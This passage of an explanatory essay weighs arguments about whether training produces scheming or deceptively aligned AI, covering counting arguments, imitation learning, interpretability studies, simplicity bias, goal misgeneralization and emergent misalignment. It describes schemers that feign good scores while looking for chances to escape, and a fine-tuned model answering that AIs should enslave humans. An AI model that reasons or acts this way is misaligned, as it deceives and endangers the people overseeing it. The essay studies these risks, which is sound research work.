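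Carlsmith warns that a count can mislead if it ignores how strongly training selects for some goals over others. A schemer has to do extra reasoning, such as working out that a good score serves its long-term goal and checking for chances to escape. He guesses that this extra reasoning hurts the schemer more in training than its simpler goal helps. Engineers might be able to increase the disadvantage by putting models under time pressure.

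Belrose and Pope answer that even a vague version of the argument would have predicted that networks do not generalise. Carlsmith replies with an example. If you know only that a man called Bob went to a restaurant in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, a Chinese restaurant is a sensible guess. You then learn that Bob went out the week before, when he could have chosen from 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and an escape room, and that he played golf. Counting would have misled you about that outing, but you have learned little about where he eats, because for that you need to know what food he likes.

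The success of neural networks shows that training is more likely to produce some programs than others. This is evidence against scheming only if schemers lack the properties that training favours. A network that has memorised its examples behaves arbitrarily on new ones, but a schemer pursues the same goal throughout. If training favours simple programs, a schemer with a simple goal might even have an advantage. Carlsmith's reply seems right, and it means that measurements of what training favours matter far more than either side's count of possible programs.

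A count of goals, like the odds of a safe program, depends on how one sorts the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and someone draws a random straight line across the circle. What is the chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle?

- If you join two random points on the edge, the chance is 1/3.
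- If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle, the chance is 1/2.
- If you pick a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the line, the chance is 1/4.

All three methods are random, and the question has no answer until one is specified. A reader objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of counting. The reply was that this is just a counting argument about counting arguments. Still, the essay treats deep uncertainty as a reason to doubt both optimists and pessimists, and participants in the discussion accept that counts can provide weak evidence.

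Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained program has a goal that could be counted. A part labelled "objective" inside a program need not make the whole program pursue that objective cleverly. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many possible treatment plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the lowest-scoring plan. If it compared a vast number of plans, it would probably pick an odd one that happened to fool the scorer, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They see no reason to expect it to hack its own server or blackmail the management, even though one could describe its goal as avoiding lawsuits.

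This is a good warning about the word "goal", but it doesn't rule out a program having goals in the ordinary sense. Carlsmith points out that people buy plane tickets to New York because they want to go there. An AI that planned that way would have a goal in a sense that matters for safety, whatever philosophers say about goals in general.

### What Yudkowsky's texts claim

Some defenders say the argument from the size of the space of minds was only ever meant to show that a dangerous AI is possible. Gyges calls this a "motte and bailey", meaning asserting a bold claim but defending only a modest one when challenged. Yudkowsky's writings support this charge in some places but not others.

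The trillion-bit passage from 2008 fits the modest reading, since its conclusions are about what the space contains. So does a LessWrong page on the orthogonality thesis (the idea that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal), which repeats the argument with a million bits. A text from 2013 gives Gyges more support. It warns that a superintelligence with a "randomly generated utility function", meaning a random way of scoring outcomes, would do nothing that people find worthwhile. This example involves a random draw, although the sentence does not describe training as one.

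In a 2022 list of dangers, Yudkowsky wrote of "unbounded degrees of freedom" in what an AI might want. Gyges considers this a better argument but says it still relies on counting. Yudkowsky also argues in the list, as Davis mentions, that the simplest rule that fits the training data may not be the rule people wanted. That is a claim about inductive bias, and it could be true even if there were very few programs to choose from.

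The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is also mixed. It claims that a mature AI's preferences would almost certainly differ from ours "no matter how it was trained", which fits Gyges's reading because it makes the details of training irrelevant. The book's website also supports that reading. To explain why an AI would pursue anything other than what its training aimed at, it says "there are many ways to perform well in training."

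The book's main thesis, however, covers only AI built with something like current techniques. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which is hostile to the book, describes the support for that thesis as an analogy with evolution. The analogy may be weak, but it is an argument about what a selection process does. So Gyges's claim that counting has always been the core of the case goes too far, though counting clearly plays a part.

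Davis, who thinks AI may well kill everyone, objected that the website's answer would apply to everything deep learning does. There are also many ways for an image classifier or a speech synthesiser to perform well in training, and these products work. He gave the example of a video-game agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games fixed the problem, although astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted those games. Byrnes answered that this agent is far too simple to scheme, so its behaviour is little evidence about programs that could.

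In a related exchange, a defender of the book's arguments accepted that networks tend to learn simple functions, but still worried that nobody knows which training data would make the simplest function a safe one. This position is stronger than the original and doesn't depend on how many programs there are.

### Programs that learn by imitating people

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter make a separate argument for safety that doesn't involve counting programs. They consider a very advanced program trained only to predict what a person would do. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would then let everyone die. A program that did both would be a very poor imitation of a human, and its training pushes it towards accurate imitation.

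Cohen and Hutter then rebut six arguments for the opposite view, most of which involve some part of the program taking over the whole. One argument is that a program that imitates people making plans must contain a planner, and that the planner will find that the best plan is to seize control. They reply that a plan has no effect until someone carries it out. The program may work out which emails a person would send to get some computers built, but the computers won't be built unless something sends the emails. They add that an imitator only needs to model the slightly lazy planning that people actually do.

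Another of the six is Christiano's argument about simulated beings who send out false predictions. In this argument, the beings save the predictor some work by choosing which worlds are worth imitating. Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor could choose from the same set of worlds directly, which gives a simpler explanation of the data because it leaves out the beings.

Cohen and Hutter also apply this approach to deceptive alignment. A deceptive imitator would need one part that works out what a person would do and another that approves this output until training ends. The second part only approves during training, so a constant signal could replace it. Training should therefore gradually remove that part or put its weights to better use. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, partly because it depends on how the network is built. Hubinger also considers deceptive alignment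 unlikely in models that have only learned to predict, and worries more about later stages of training.

Cohen and Hutter explicitly exclude reinforcement learning agents and other long-term planning systems from their safety argument, because training makes these systems as competent as possible instead of as human as possible. They think such systems could cause human extinction. Companies usually train language models to predict human text first and then reward them for good answers or completed tasks, so the argument covers the first stage but not all of the second.

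How much protection survives depends on how strongly the reward changes the model. Engineers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original imitator. Belrose and Pope note that reward then works like evidence that updates the imitator's starting probabilities. In the ideal case, the result is

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(x)$ is the probability that the imitator gives response x, r(x) is the reward for it, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the imitator would produce a certain harmful plan once in a million tries, and that the plan earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. If β is 0.1, the trained model produces the plan about 2% of the time. If β is 0.05, it does so more than 99% of the time.

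Belrose and Pope say that even reinforcement learning without a penalty is a generalised form of imitation, in which the model copies attempts that earned more reward than expected and moves away from those that earned less. But the model is then copying its own attempts rather than those of humans, so it no longer helps that no human has ever taken control of humanity.

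## Whether training finds real algorithms

Every trained network counts as a program in the sense used so far, but so does a table of stored answers, which is useless for any question that isn't in it. People who worry about what training may find are thinking of a procedure that also works in situations the training data never covered. If networks only stored answers, or drew smooth curves through their training examples, a bigger search would mostly find bigger tables and better curves.

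### Furman's hypothesis

In January 2026 the researcher Zach Furman argued that deep learning works because it searches for simple programs that explain the data. He calls this a tractable form of program synthesis and compares it to Solomonoff induction, an idealised search that no computer can carry out. He defines a program as a solution built from simple pieces, each of which handles only a few inputs. A lookup table doesn't qualify, because its single step depends on the whole input. Furman says the idea is common among researchers at leading AI companies, and that he mainly wanted to put the evidence in one place.

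Some of his evidence comes from looking inside networks. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues traced the connections in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One neuron responds to dog heads and gets its input from neurons that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. A car neuron similarly combines input from neurons that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. The network uses the same edge detectors to recognise faces, wheels and buildings.

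The rest of the evidence is indirect. In a 2017 experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on correctly labelled photographs, and it did well on new ones. When they trained the same kind of network on randomly shuffled labels, it memorised them all and learned nothing useful. Furman's explanation is that a short program can produce the correct labels but not the shuffled ones, so training finds the short program when there is one. But a preference for smooth curves would also explain the result, so the experiment is weak evidence that training finds programs in particular.

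Furman admits to two large gaps in the theory. The first is that programs are made of separate parts, while weights change smoothly. Suppose network A has a subroutine that network B lacks. If someone gradually changes the weights from B's to A's, the behaviour also changes gradually, and there is no obvious point at which the subroutine appears. So nobody can yet say exactly which settings of the weights contain which program. The second gap is that gradient descent only follows the local slope of the loss, and the loss doesn't measure simplicity. Furman cannot explain why gradient descent would find simple programs, let alone find them efficiently.

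In *Spaces of programs and synthesis*, dmurfet (2018) noted the first gap: mathematicians had a good theory of programs but no proper theory of "spaces" of programs. The note also quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who held that changing a single bit of a program can have drastic consequences, and that small changes would never correspond to small effects in computing. Neural networks are a partial counterexample, because training depends on small changes to the weights having small effects.

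One of Furman's critics, who had done a PhD in a program synthesis lab, objected that "program synthesis" already refers to practical techniques for generating code from a specification or examples. On a first reading, the critic also thought the thesis amounted to saying that programs are fancy curves. Furman replied that his claim was less obvious than that, because fitting a polynomial to data is not a search through programs in any interesting sense. Whoever chose polynomials has already decided what kind of answer to expect. The critic then wondered who would disagree with Furman, but expected trained networks to be organized like living things, with many separate parts and many fragile, tangled connections.

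Like Belrose, another reader argued that networks of one design don't come in shorter and longer versions, and thought Furman should talk about simple functions instead. Furman answered that two networks can compute the same function by different methods, and that further training can then change them in different ways. This seems right, but it makes the hypothesis a claim about methods, so the best evidence for it has to come from networks whose methods people have worked out.

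### A network that adds by rotating

The best-known example is a small network that adds numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It quickly got all the training pairs right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

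The training data contained only questions and answers, not a method for adding. Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's method from its weights, and it resembles reading a clock. On a clock, 10 hours is a turn of 300 degrees and 5 hours is a turn of 150 degrees. Together they make 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees, so five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. The network similarly converts each number a into an angle wa, where w is a whole-number multiple of 1/113 of a full turn. It represents this angle by its cosine and sine.

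The network then has to add two angles when all it has are their cosines and sines. According to Nanda and colleagues, it uses these identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

In the clock example, the cosines are 0.5 and −0.87, and the sines are −0.87 and 0.5. The first identity gives −0.43 + 0.43 = 0, and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

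Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The right answer scores 1 and every wrong answer scores lower. But with a single value of w, some wrong answer always scores 0.998, which is too close to 1. So the network uses five values of w (14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn) and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6.

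Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. The network's representations of the numbers repeated at just a few frequencies, including these five. Of the 512 neurons in its main layer, 433 closely followed a formula that used only one of the frequencies. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

The most convincing evidence came from altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the loss. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the parts the explanation left out were slightly harmful. If the network had been a table of answers, removing most of its contents should have ruined its performance.

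Checking earlier stages of training showed that the jump was less sudden than it looked. The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the rotation method, while its accuracy on new pairs barely changed. That accuracy jumped only when the network then lost the memorised answers. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls grokking the setting where researchers have most completely tracked a mechanism as it forms.

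### A rival account of the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, soon reported that similar networks could add in a different way. They called the method above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points, which usually gives a point inside the circle. On a clock face, 10 and 5 add up to 3, and so do 1 and 2. The average of the first pair lies towards 7.5 and the average of the second towards 1.5, which is directly opposite. Both averages are therefore on the same line through the centre, and the network can find the sum by working out which line the average is on.

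This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The average of 1 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, though the sums differ. The networks compensated by using several circles that put the numbers in different orders. In a network that added modulo 59, one circle alone gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in this network's output scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

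Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in a network's design could lead training to quite different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, arguing that all these networks use versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, although either remainder alone would fit several numbers. The neurons narrow down the answer in a similar but less precise way. Each one responds to a range of possible answers, and the right answer is where the ranges overlap.

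In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. The neurons in both networks formed the same flat disc, which is what averaging two points on a circle would produce. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

If they are right, the identities for adding angles don't correctly describe the middle of the calculation in networks of this type. Nanda and colleagues' tests of the final scores still hold, because both methods end with cosines of w(a + b − c). Neither side thinks the networks are lookup tables, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found numbers arranged in a circle. But this is probably the most closely studied program that training has found, and nearly three years later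 researchers were still correcting the description of one of its main steps.

### Planning in a box-pushing game

Addition needs no planning, so networks that learn to add provide little evidence about whether training finds the learned optimizers that worry Hubinger and colleagues. Better evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless move can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

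In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues used trial and error to train a network to play Sokoban. They gave it no model of the game's rules and no search routine, but it played as if it planned ahead. It also solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move. In 2024 Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues found that such a network often pauses for a few steps before acting, and that its plan changes faster during those pauses.

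That behaviour could still have come from a large stock of habits. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) therefore looked for plans inside a network of the same design. The paper counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. Very simple classifiers could predict from the network's activity which way it would later push a box off each square. These predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes became more accurate when the network had extra time. In some puzzles the network first formed an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first was blocked.

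Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plans. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, and altered the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the long one. Depending on the layer they altered, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with about 30% for random alterations of similar size. Redirecting a box worked less often, in 56% to 81% of cases, but random alterations worked in at most 32%. The plans therefore affect what the agent does.

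*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the network plans. The network keeps 96 grids of numbers, 59 of which record where the agent or a box will move. It starts routes at the boxes and at the targets and extends them one square at a time. When a route hits a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase the last few steps, which lets another route grow in their place. Stronger routes also suppress weaker ones that conflict with them. Clearing the long-term memory in the 59 grids cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while clearing it in the other 37 cut the share by 10.5%.

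The network therefore searches in Wentworth's broad sense, by repairing and extending partial plans. Vendrov thought training would rarely favour a different kind of search, which lists many complete plans and picks the best. The network's design made planning easier, since its memory is laid out like the board and it repeats the same calculation several times per move. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a different type of network, but they say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

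### Language models and collections of rules

There is good evidence that language models also plan ahead, though only by one line of verse. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activity represented "rabbit" as a possible last word. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model ended the line with "habit". When they added a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to that word.

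The same model's arithmetic looks less like an algorithm. To add 36 and 59, it used one pathway to estimate the size of the answer and another to find the last digit. The second pathway relied on the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had reported something similar in several other language models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). Most of the important neurons followed narrow rules. A neuron might respond only when one of the numbers was in a certain range, and then raise the probability of a set of possible answers. Together, many such rules explained most of the models' accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models had neither memorised the answers nor learned a general algorithm, but relied on a "bag of heuristics".

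This is a problem for a strong version of Furman's hypothesis, because a collection of rules may fail on numbers longer than those in training, while the method taught in schools works for numbers of any length. It also weakens Hubinger and colleagues' reason for expecting a coherent goal.

But the difference between rules and algorithms depends partly on how closely you look. In McCracken and colleagues' account of modular addition, each neuron also follows a narrow rule and responds to a limited range of answers. The rules form an algorithm because they overlap in a systematic way, which nobody could see by looking at one neuron. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied some of the same language models as Nikankin and colleagues and concluded that the models add by rotating numbers, much as in the Clock. Both descriptions may be partly right. To choose between them, researchers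 who find neurons that follow rules must also work out how the rules fit together and whether a short description covers all of them.

### What a single pass can compute

A network that has to answer immediately cannot run some algorithms. Suppose someone hides five different coins under five cups and swaps two cups at a time, and you must use a list of the swaps to say where each coin ends up. A person would follow the swaps in order. A language model that answers in a single pass has only as many rounds of calculation as it has layers, however long the list is.

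The model can use fewer rounds by working in parallel. It could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which would take six rounds for 64 swaps. But a thousand swaps would take ten rounds and a million would take twenty, so a long enough list would need more rounds than the model has.

In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a general version of this limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. Their proof covers transformers, the design behind most language models, as long as the numbers inside them have realistic precision. In one pass, such a network can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve for inputs of any length. Computer scientists generally believe that the cup problem is outside this class. If they are right, no fixed network can handle lists of every length in one pass,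 though a bigger network can handle longer lists.

Writing out the intermediate steps removes this obstacle. If the model writes down the position of every coin after each swap, each new line requires only one easy change to the line before. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that if the number of written steps can grow as a fixed power of the input's length, a transformer can solve every problem that ordinary computers can solve in a similarly limited number of steps. This means that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them.

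Feedback on intermediate steps can also make a program easier to find, as with the lock that clicks after each correct character. One of Furman's readers recalled an experiment in which a network had to make several simple judgements about images and report whether an odd number of them were "yes". When training scored only the final answer, the search had little to guide it and stopped working at about four judgements. When training also scored each judgement separately, it worked with up to 20.

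For a model that writes out its steps, the program includes the text as well as the weights. A researcher who studies only one forward pass may therefore see a collection of small rules even when the whole process follows a general method.

### A test that could settle it

Furman grants that clean cases like modular addition are very rare, but he blames the tools for this. He points to a 2017 study that applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip running Atari games. The methods failed to explain the chip, even though it was certainly running programs. This is a fair reply to anyone who takes a network's messiness as proof that it contains no algorithm. But if messy results never count against the hypothesis, clean ones are only weak evidence for it, because researchers tend to choose networks they expect to understand.

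A better test would choose skills before anyone knows how easy they are to explain. For each skill, researchers would write ordinary code for the method they think a large model uses. They would then replace the relevant parts of the model with that code, one step at a time, and predict which problems the altered and original models would get wrong, including problems much longer than any in training. Replacing one step at a time matters because the account of modular addition passed tests of its final scores while an intermediate step was in dispute.

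If short code matched the model's successes and failures on most skills, Furman would be largely right, but if the code needed another rule for every new range of inputs, the model would be a collection of rules. The result could easily differ from skill to skill. It would then be useful to know how often each result occurs, especially among the skills that could do harm.

Taufeeque and colleagues have done a small part of this for Sokoban. They trained their network only on 10-by-10 boards. After identifying the weights that extend a route, they multiplied those weights by 1.4, and the network solved a 40-by-40 puzzle. This is strong evidence that they had found a method that works beyond the training boards. They still could not say what 21 of the network's 96 grids were for.

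## Which programs training favours

Both sides of the counting dispute agree that one should count settings of the weights, and that nobody can do this for a large network. Since 2018, researchers have estimated the count for very small networks by choosing weights at random and recording what the network computes.

### Random weights mostly compute simple functions

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) examines a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The network could express nearly all of the $2^{128}$ possible functions. The researchers drew its weights at random up to ten billion times, without any training, and recorded which function each draw produced.

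If every function had been equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never have produced the same one twice. Instead, some functions came up again and again. Ranked from the most common to the least, their probabilities closely followed

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}$$

where r is the rank. The most common function turns up in about 1.1% of draws and the tenth in about 0.1%. If the formula holds for the whole list, the rarest function is some 39 orders of magnitude less likely than the most common. That figure is an extrapolation, because ten billion draws reach only the top of the list.

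The common functions were all simple. To measure simplicity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote out each function's 128 answers as a string and tested how far it could be compressed. A string of 128 yeses compresses to almost nothing, while a random string hardly compresses at all. So Nesov was right, at least about small networks like this one, that simple behaviours take up far more of the space of settings than complicated ones.

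A proof in *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, October 2026) helps to explain why training might favour functions that a small network can compute. Suppose a large network has W units in each layer, and a small network with w units in each layer could fit the data. The large network can hold a copy of the small one. In each layer, only about w × W of the large network's W × W weights feed into the copy, and these have to be roughly right. The others can take almost any value as long as the output doesn't depend on what they compute. If w is 10 and W is 1,000, about 99% of the weights are free. A function that needs all 1,000 units leaves none free, so far fewer settings of the weights compute it.

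These free weights play the same role as the ignored comments in Hubinger's argument about counting programs. In this respect neural networks are like programs with comments, although Belrose had objected that they are nothing like them.

Madhow and Wang use this to bound the errors of what they call the "dumbest possible" learner, which picks at random from all the settings that fit n training examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its error rate on new examples is at most about

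$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

With w = 10, d = 5, W = 1,000 and D = 20, the top line of the bound is a million, compared with about 20 million weights in the large network. The bound guarantees little when only a large network can fit the data.

### How strong the preference has to be

Even a very strong preference for simple functions can be too weak to make a random draw usually produce one. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so the vast majority of functions are complicated. To offset this, each extra bit has to make an individual function about half as likely. If each bit instead divided a function's probability by only 1.8, the functions with 50 extra bits would together be about 190 times more likely than the simpler ones, and a random draw would usually give a complicated function.

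Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by weakening the preference for simple functions. They used a type of unit for which larger starting weights make complicated functions more common, trained networks on 64 of the 128 cases in the seven-input problem, and tested them on the rest. With small starting weights, the preference almost exactly cancelled the growth in the number of functions with complexity, and the networks did well when the correct rule was simple. With large starting weights, the networks did much worse on simple rules, even though the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times more likely than the average function. A learner with no preference did no better than chance, as expected from Belrose and Pope's count of functions.

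When the correct rule was close to random, every network did badly. Larger starting weights also made networks worse at classifying real images. These results are better evidence than the 2018 experiment, which could not rule out that some other property of networks explained their success.

### What gradient descent adds

If most of the settings that fit the data generalise, gradient descent may just be a quick way to find one. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this with a network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. They trained it a million times on the same 10,000 images, from different starting weights, and recorded its answers on 100 new images. They compared these answers with a million samples from a formula for the answers that random weights would give if those weights fitted the training images.

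There are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ ways to label 100 images as odd or even, but the same few tens of labellings made up 90% of the results for both gradient descent and random sampling. Gradient descent mislabelled 1.88% of the new images on average, and random sampling mislabelled 1.61%. However, the formula is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues set every weight in a network to a random number between −1 and 1, checked whether the network labelled all its training images correctly, and tried again if it did not. They could use only 2 to 32 training images, because a network guessing at random would label 32 images correctly only once in 4.3 billion tries. The networks they found did about as well on 10,000 new images as networks trained by gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues concluded that, among the weight settings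 that fit the training images, those that also work well on new images take up more of the space of possible settings than those that don't. This idea is known as the volume hypothesis.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) showed that the earlier comparison had put gradient descent at a disadvantage by using starting weights between −1 and 1. These weights are so large that the loss is already tiny once the network classifies its training images correctly. The slopes are then tiny too, and training almost stops. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, gradient descent from these weights scored 83.6% on new images, and guessing weights at random scored 82.8%. With standard starting weights, gradient descent scored 96.3%, while guessing scored about the same as before. Making the network wider helped gradient descent but hardly changed the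 results of guessing.

Theory can support either answer, depending on the network's width and depth. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied a simplified network that reconstructs a table of numbers from a few measurements. They proved that choosing random weights until some fit the measurements becomes no better than ignoring the data as the network gets wider, but becomes perfect as it gets deeper, at least in the version without nonlinear units.

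The amount of data seems to explain much of the conflict between the experiments. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) trained networks of 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, on 30, 300 or 600 images from ten categories. Guessing weights at random would never fit that many images, so they used a method from physics that flips a few weights at a time and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. This pushes the search towards the rare networks that get every training image right, and they could estimate how common each combination is from the record of visits. They found that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the training set grew.

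This suggests that the 2020 result is broadly right when data is plentiful and wrong when it is scarce. If the result also held for large language models, Hubinger's preferred count would be the right one, and the chance of a schemer would depend on how many parameter settings produce one. But 600 images is a tiny training set by current standards, and Mingard and colleagues themselves think recent progress in models like GPT-4 probably depends on biases that gradient descent adds.

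### When a simple program is the wrong one

Nothing in these experiments makes the simplest program the intended one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as an attempt to describe the training data as briefly as possible. A program costs the bits needed to write it down, plus extra bits for every label that it predicts badly. With N training examples, the winner is the program p with the lowest

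$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where L is the length of the program and D is the average number of bits it wastes per example.

They tested this on pictures of handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether the digit was large or small. The shape of the digit gave the intended answer. Its colour was a simpler but less reliable clue. A faint watermark showed which batch the picture came from, and therefore how far to trust the colour, but using it meant memorising many patterns. The following made-up costs show how the best program can change:

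| Program | Length in bits | Waste per example | Total for 1,000 examples | Total for 10,000 | Total for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses colour | 100 | 0.3 | 400 | 3,100 | 30,100 |
| Uses shape | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| Uses everything, including the watermark | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Marty and colleagues' theory predicts that training will favour the colour program with 1,000 examples, the shape program with 10,000, and a program that memorises the watermarks with 100,000. This last program may fail on pictures from a new batch. The researchers found that real networks went through the same sequence. More data can therefore remove one unintended program and later introduce another.

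### The agent that ran past the coin

The same problem affects agents. Davis's example of the agent that learned to go right instead of collecting the coin comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who trained it in a platform game called CoinRun. When they moved the coin, the agent still jumped over gaps and dodged enemies skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

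In another game, the agent earned its reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to pick up every one. In levels with plenty of keys, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

These agents need not be learned optimizers. A habit of moving right would be enough to explain the CoinRun result, without any plan to reach the wall. The experiments do show that skill can carry over to new situations when the intended goal does not.

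The compression account helps explain why moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels made this failure much less common. If there are 100,000 levels, a program that always runs to the right fails in up to 2,000 of them, and recording those errors soon takes more space than the extra code needed to look for the coin. This supports Davis's point that the huge number of strange rules that fit the data need not matter. But the researchers could fix the problem only because they knew which two goals to tell apart.

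In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that ordinary training maximises the average score, so it can neglect a rare kind of level. They studied methods that look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and train on those more often. In simple grid worlds, these methods made the agents more likely to pursue the intended goal, though not in every case. Engineers no longer have to identify the levels that reveal a wrong goal, but the method must still be able to generate them.

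Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in their book that training may be so chaotic that running it twice would produce AIs with different preferences. The digit experiment from 2020 seems to contradict this, because a million training runs mostly gave the same few tens of labellings. But its test images were much like its training images. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it usually went for the gem. In 2023 Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of this maze and found that the preference could change when they changed only the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training.

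Training can therefore make an AI's behaviour very predictable on familiar inputs and still leave its behaviour on new ones to chance. The safety of a powerful AI depends partly on how many of the situations it meets are like the mazes with a red line and a yellow gem, where training hasn't settled what it will do.

### Insecure code and general hostility

A language model's weights are already far from random when fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) begins. Gan and Isola show why this matters with a small network that predicts how a curve continues. Before any training, 1,000 small random changes to its weights had almost no effect on its predictions. After it had trained on waves, straight lines and several other shapes, similar changes made it continue a curve in many different ways, all resembling shapes it had seen. The programs close to a trained network are mostly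 variations on what it has already learned, which for a language model includes the many villains in its training text.

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that they had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples. In each one, a user asked for help and received code with a security flaw that nobody mentioned. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave such answers about 6% of the time.

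Models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on secure code did not become hostile. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The hostility must therefore have come from what the code implied about its writer.

The size of the effect varies widely. Craig Dickson repeated the experiment on nine newer open models in 2025, and only 0.68% of their answers were misaligned, compared with 0.07% before fine-tuning. When Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues instead fine-tuned open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips about extreme sports, up to 40% of the answers were misaligned.

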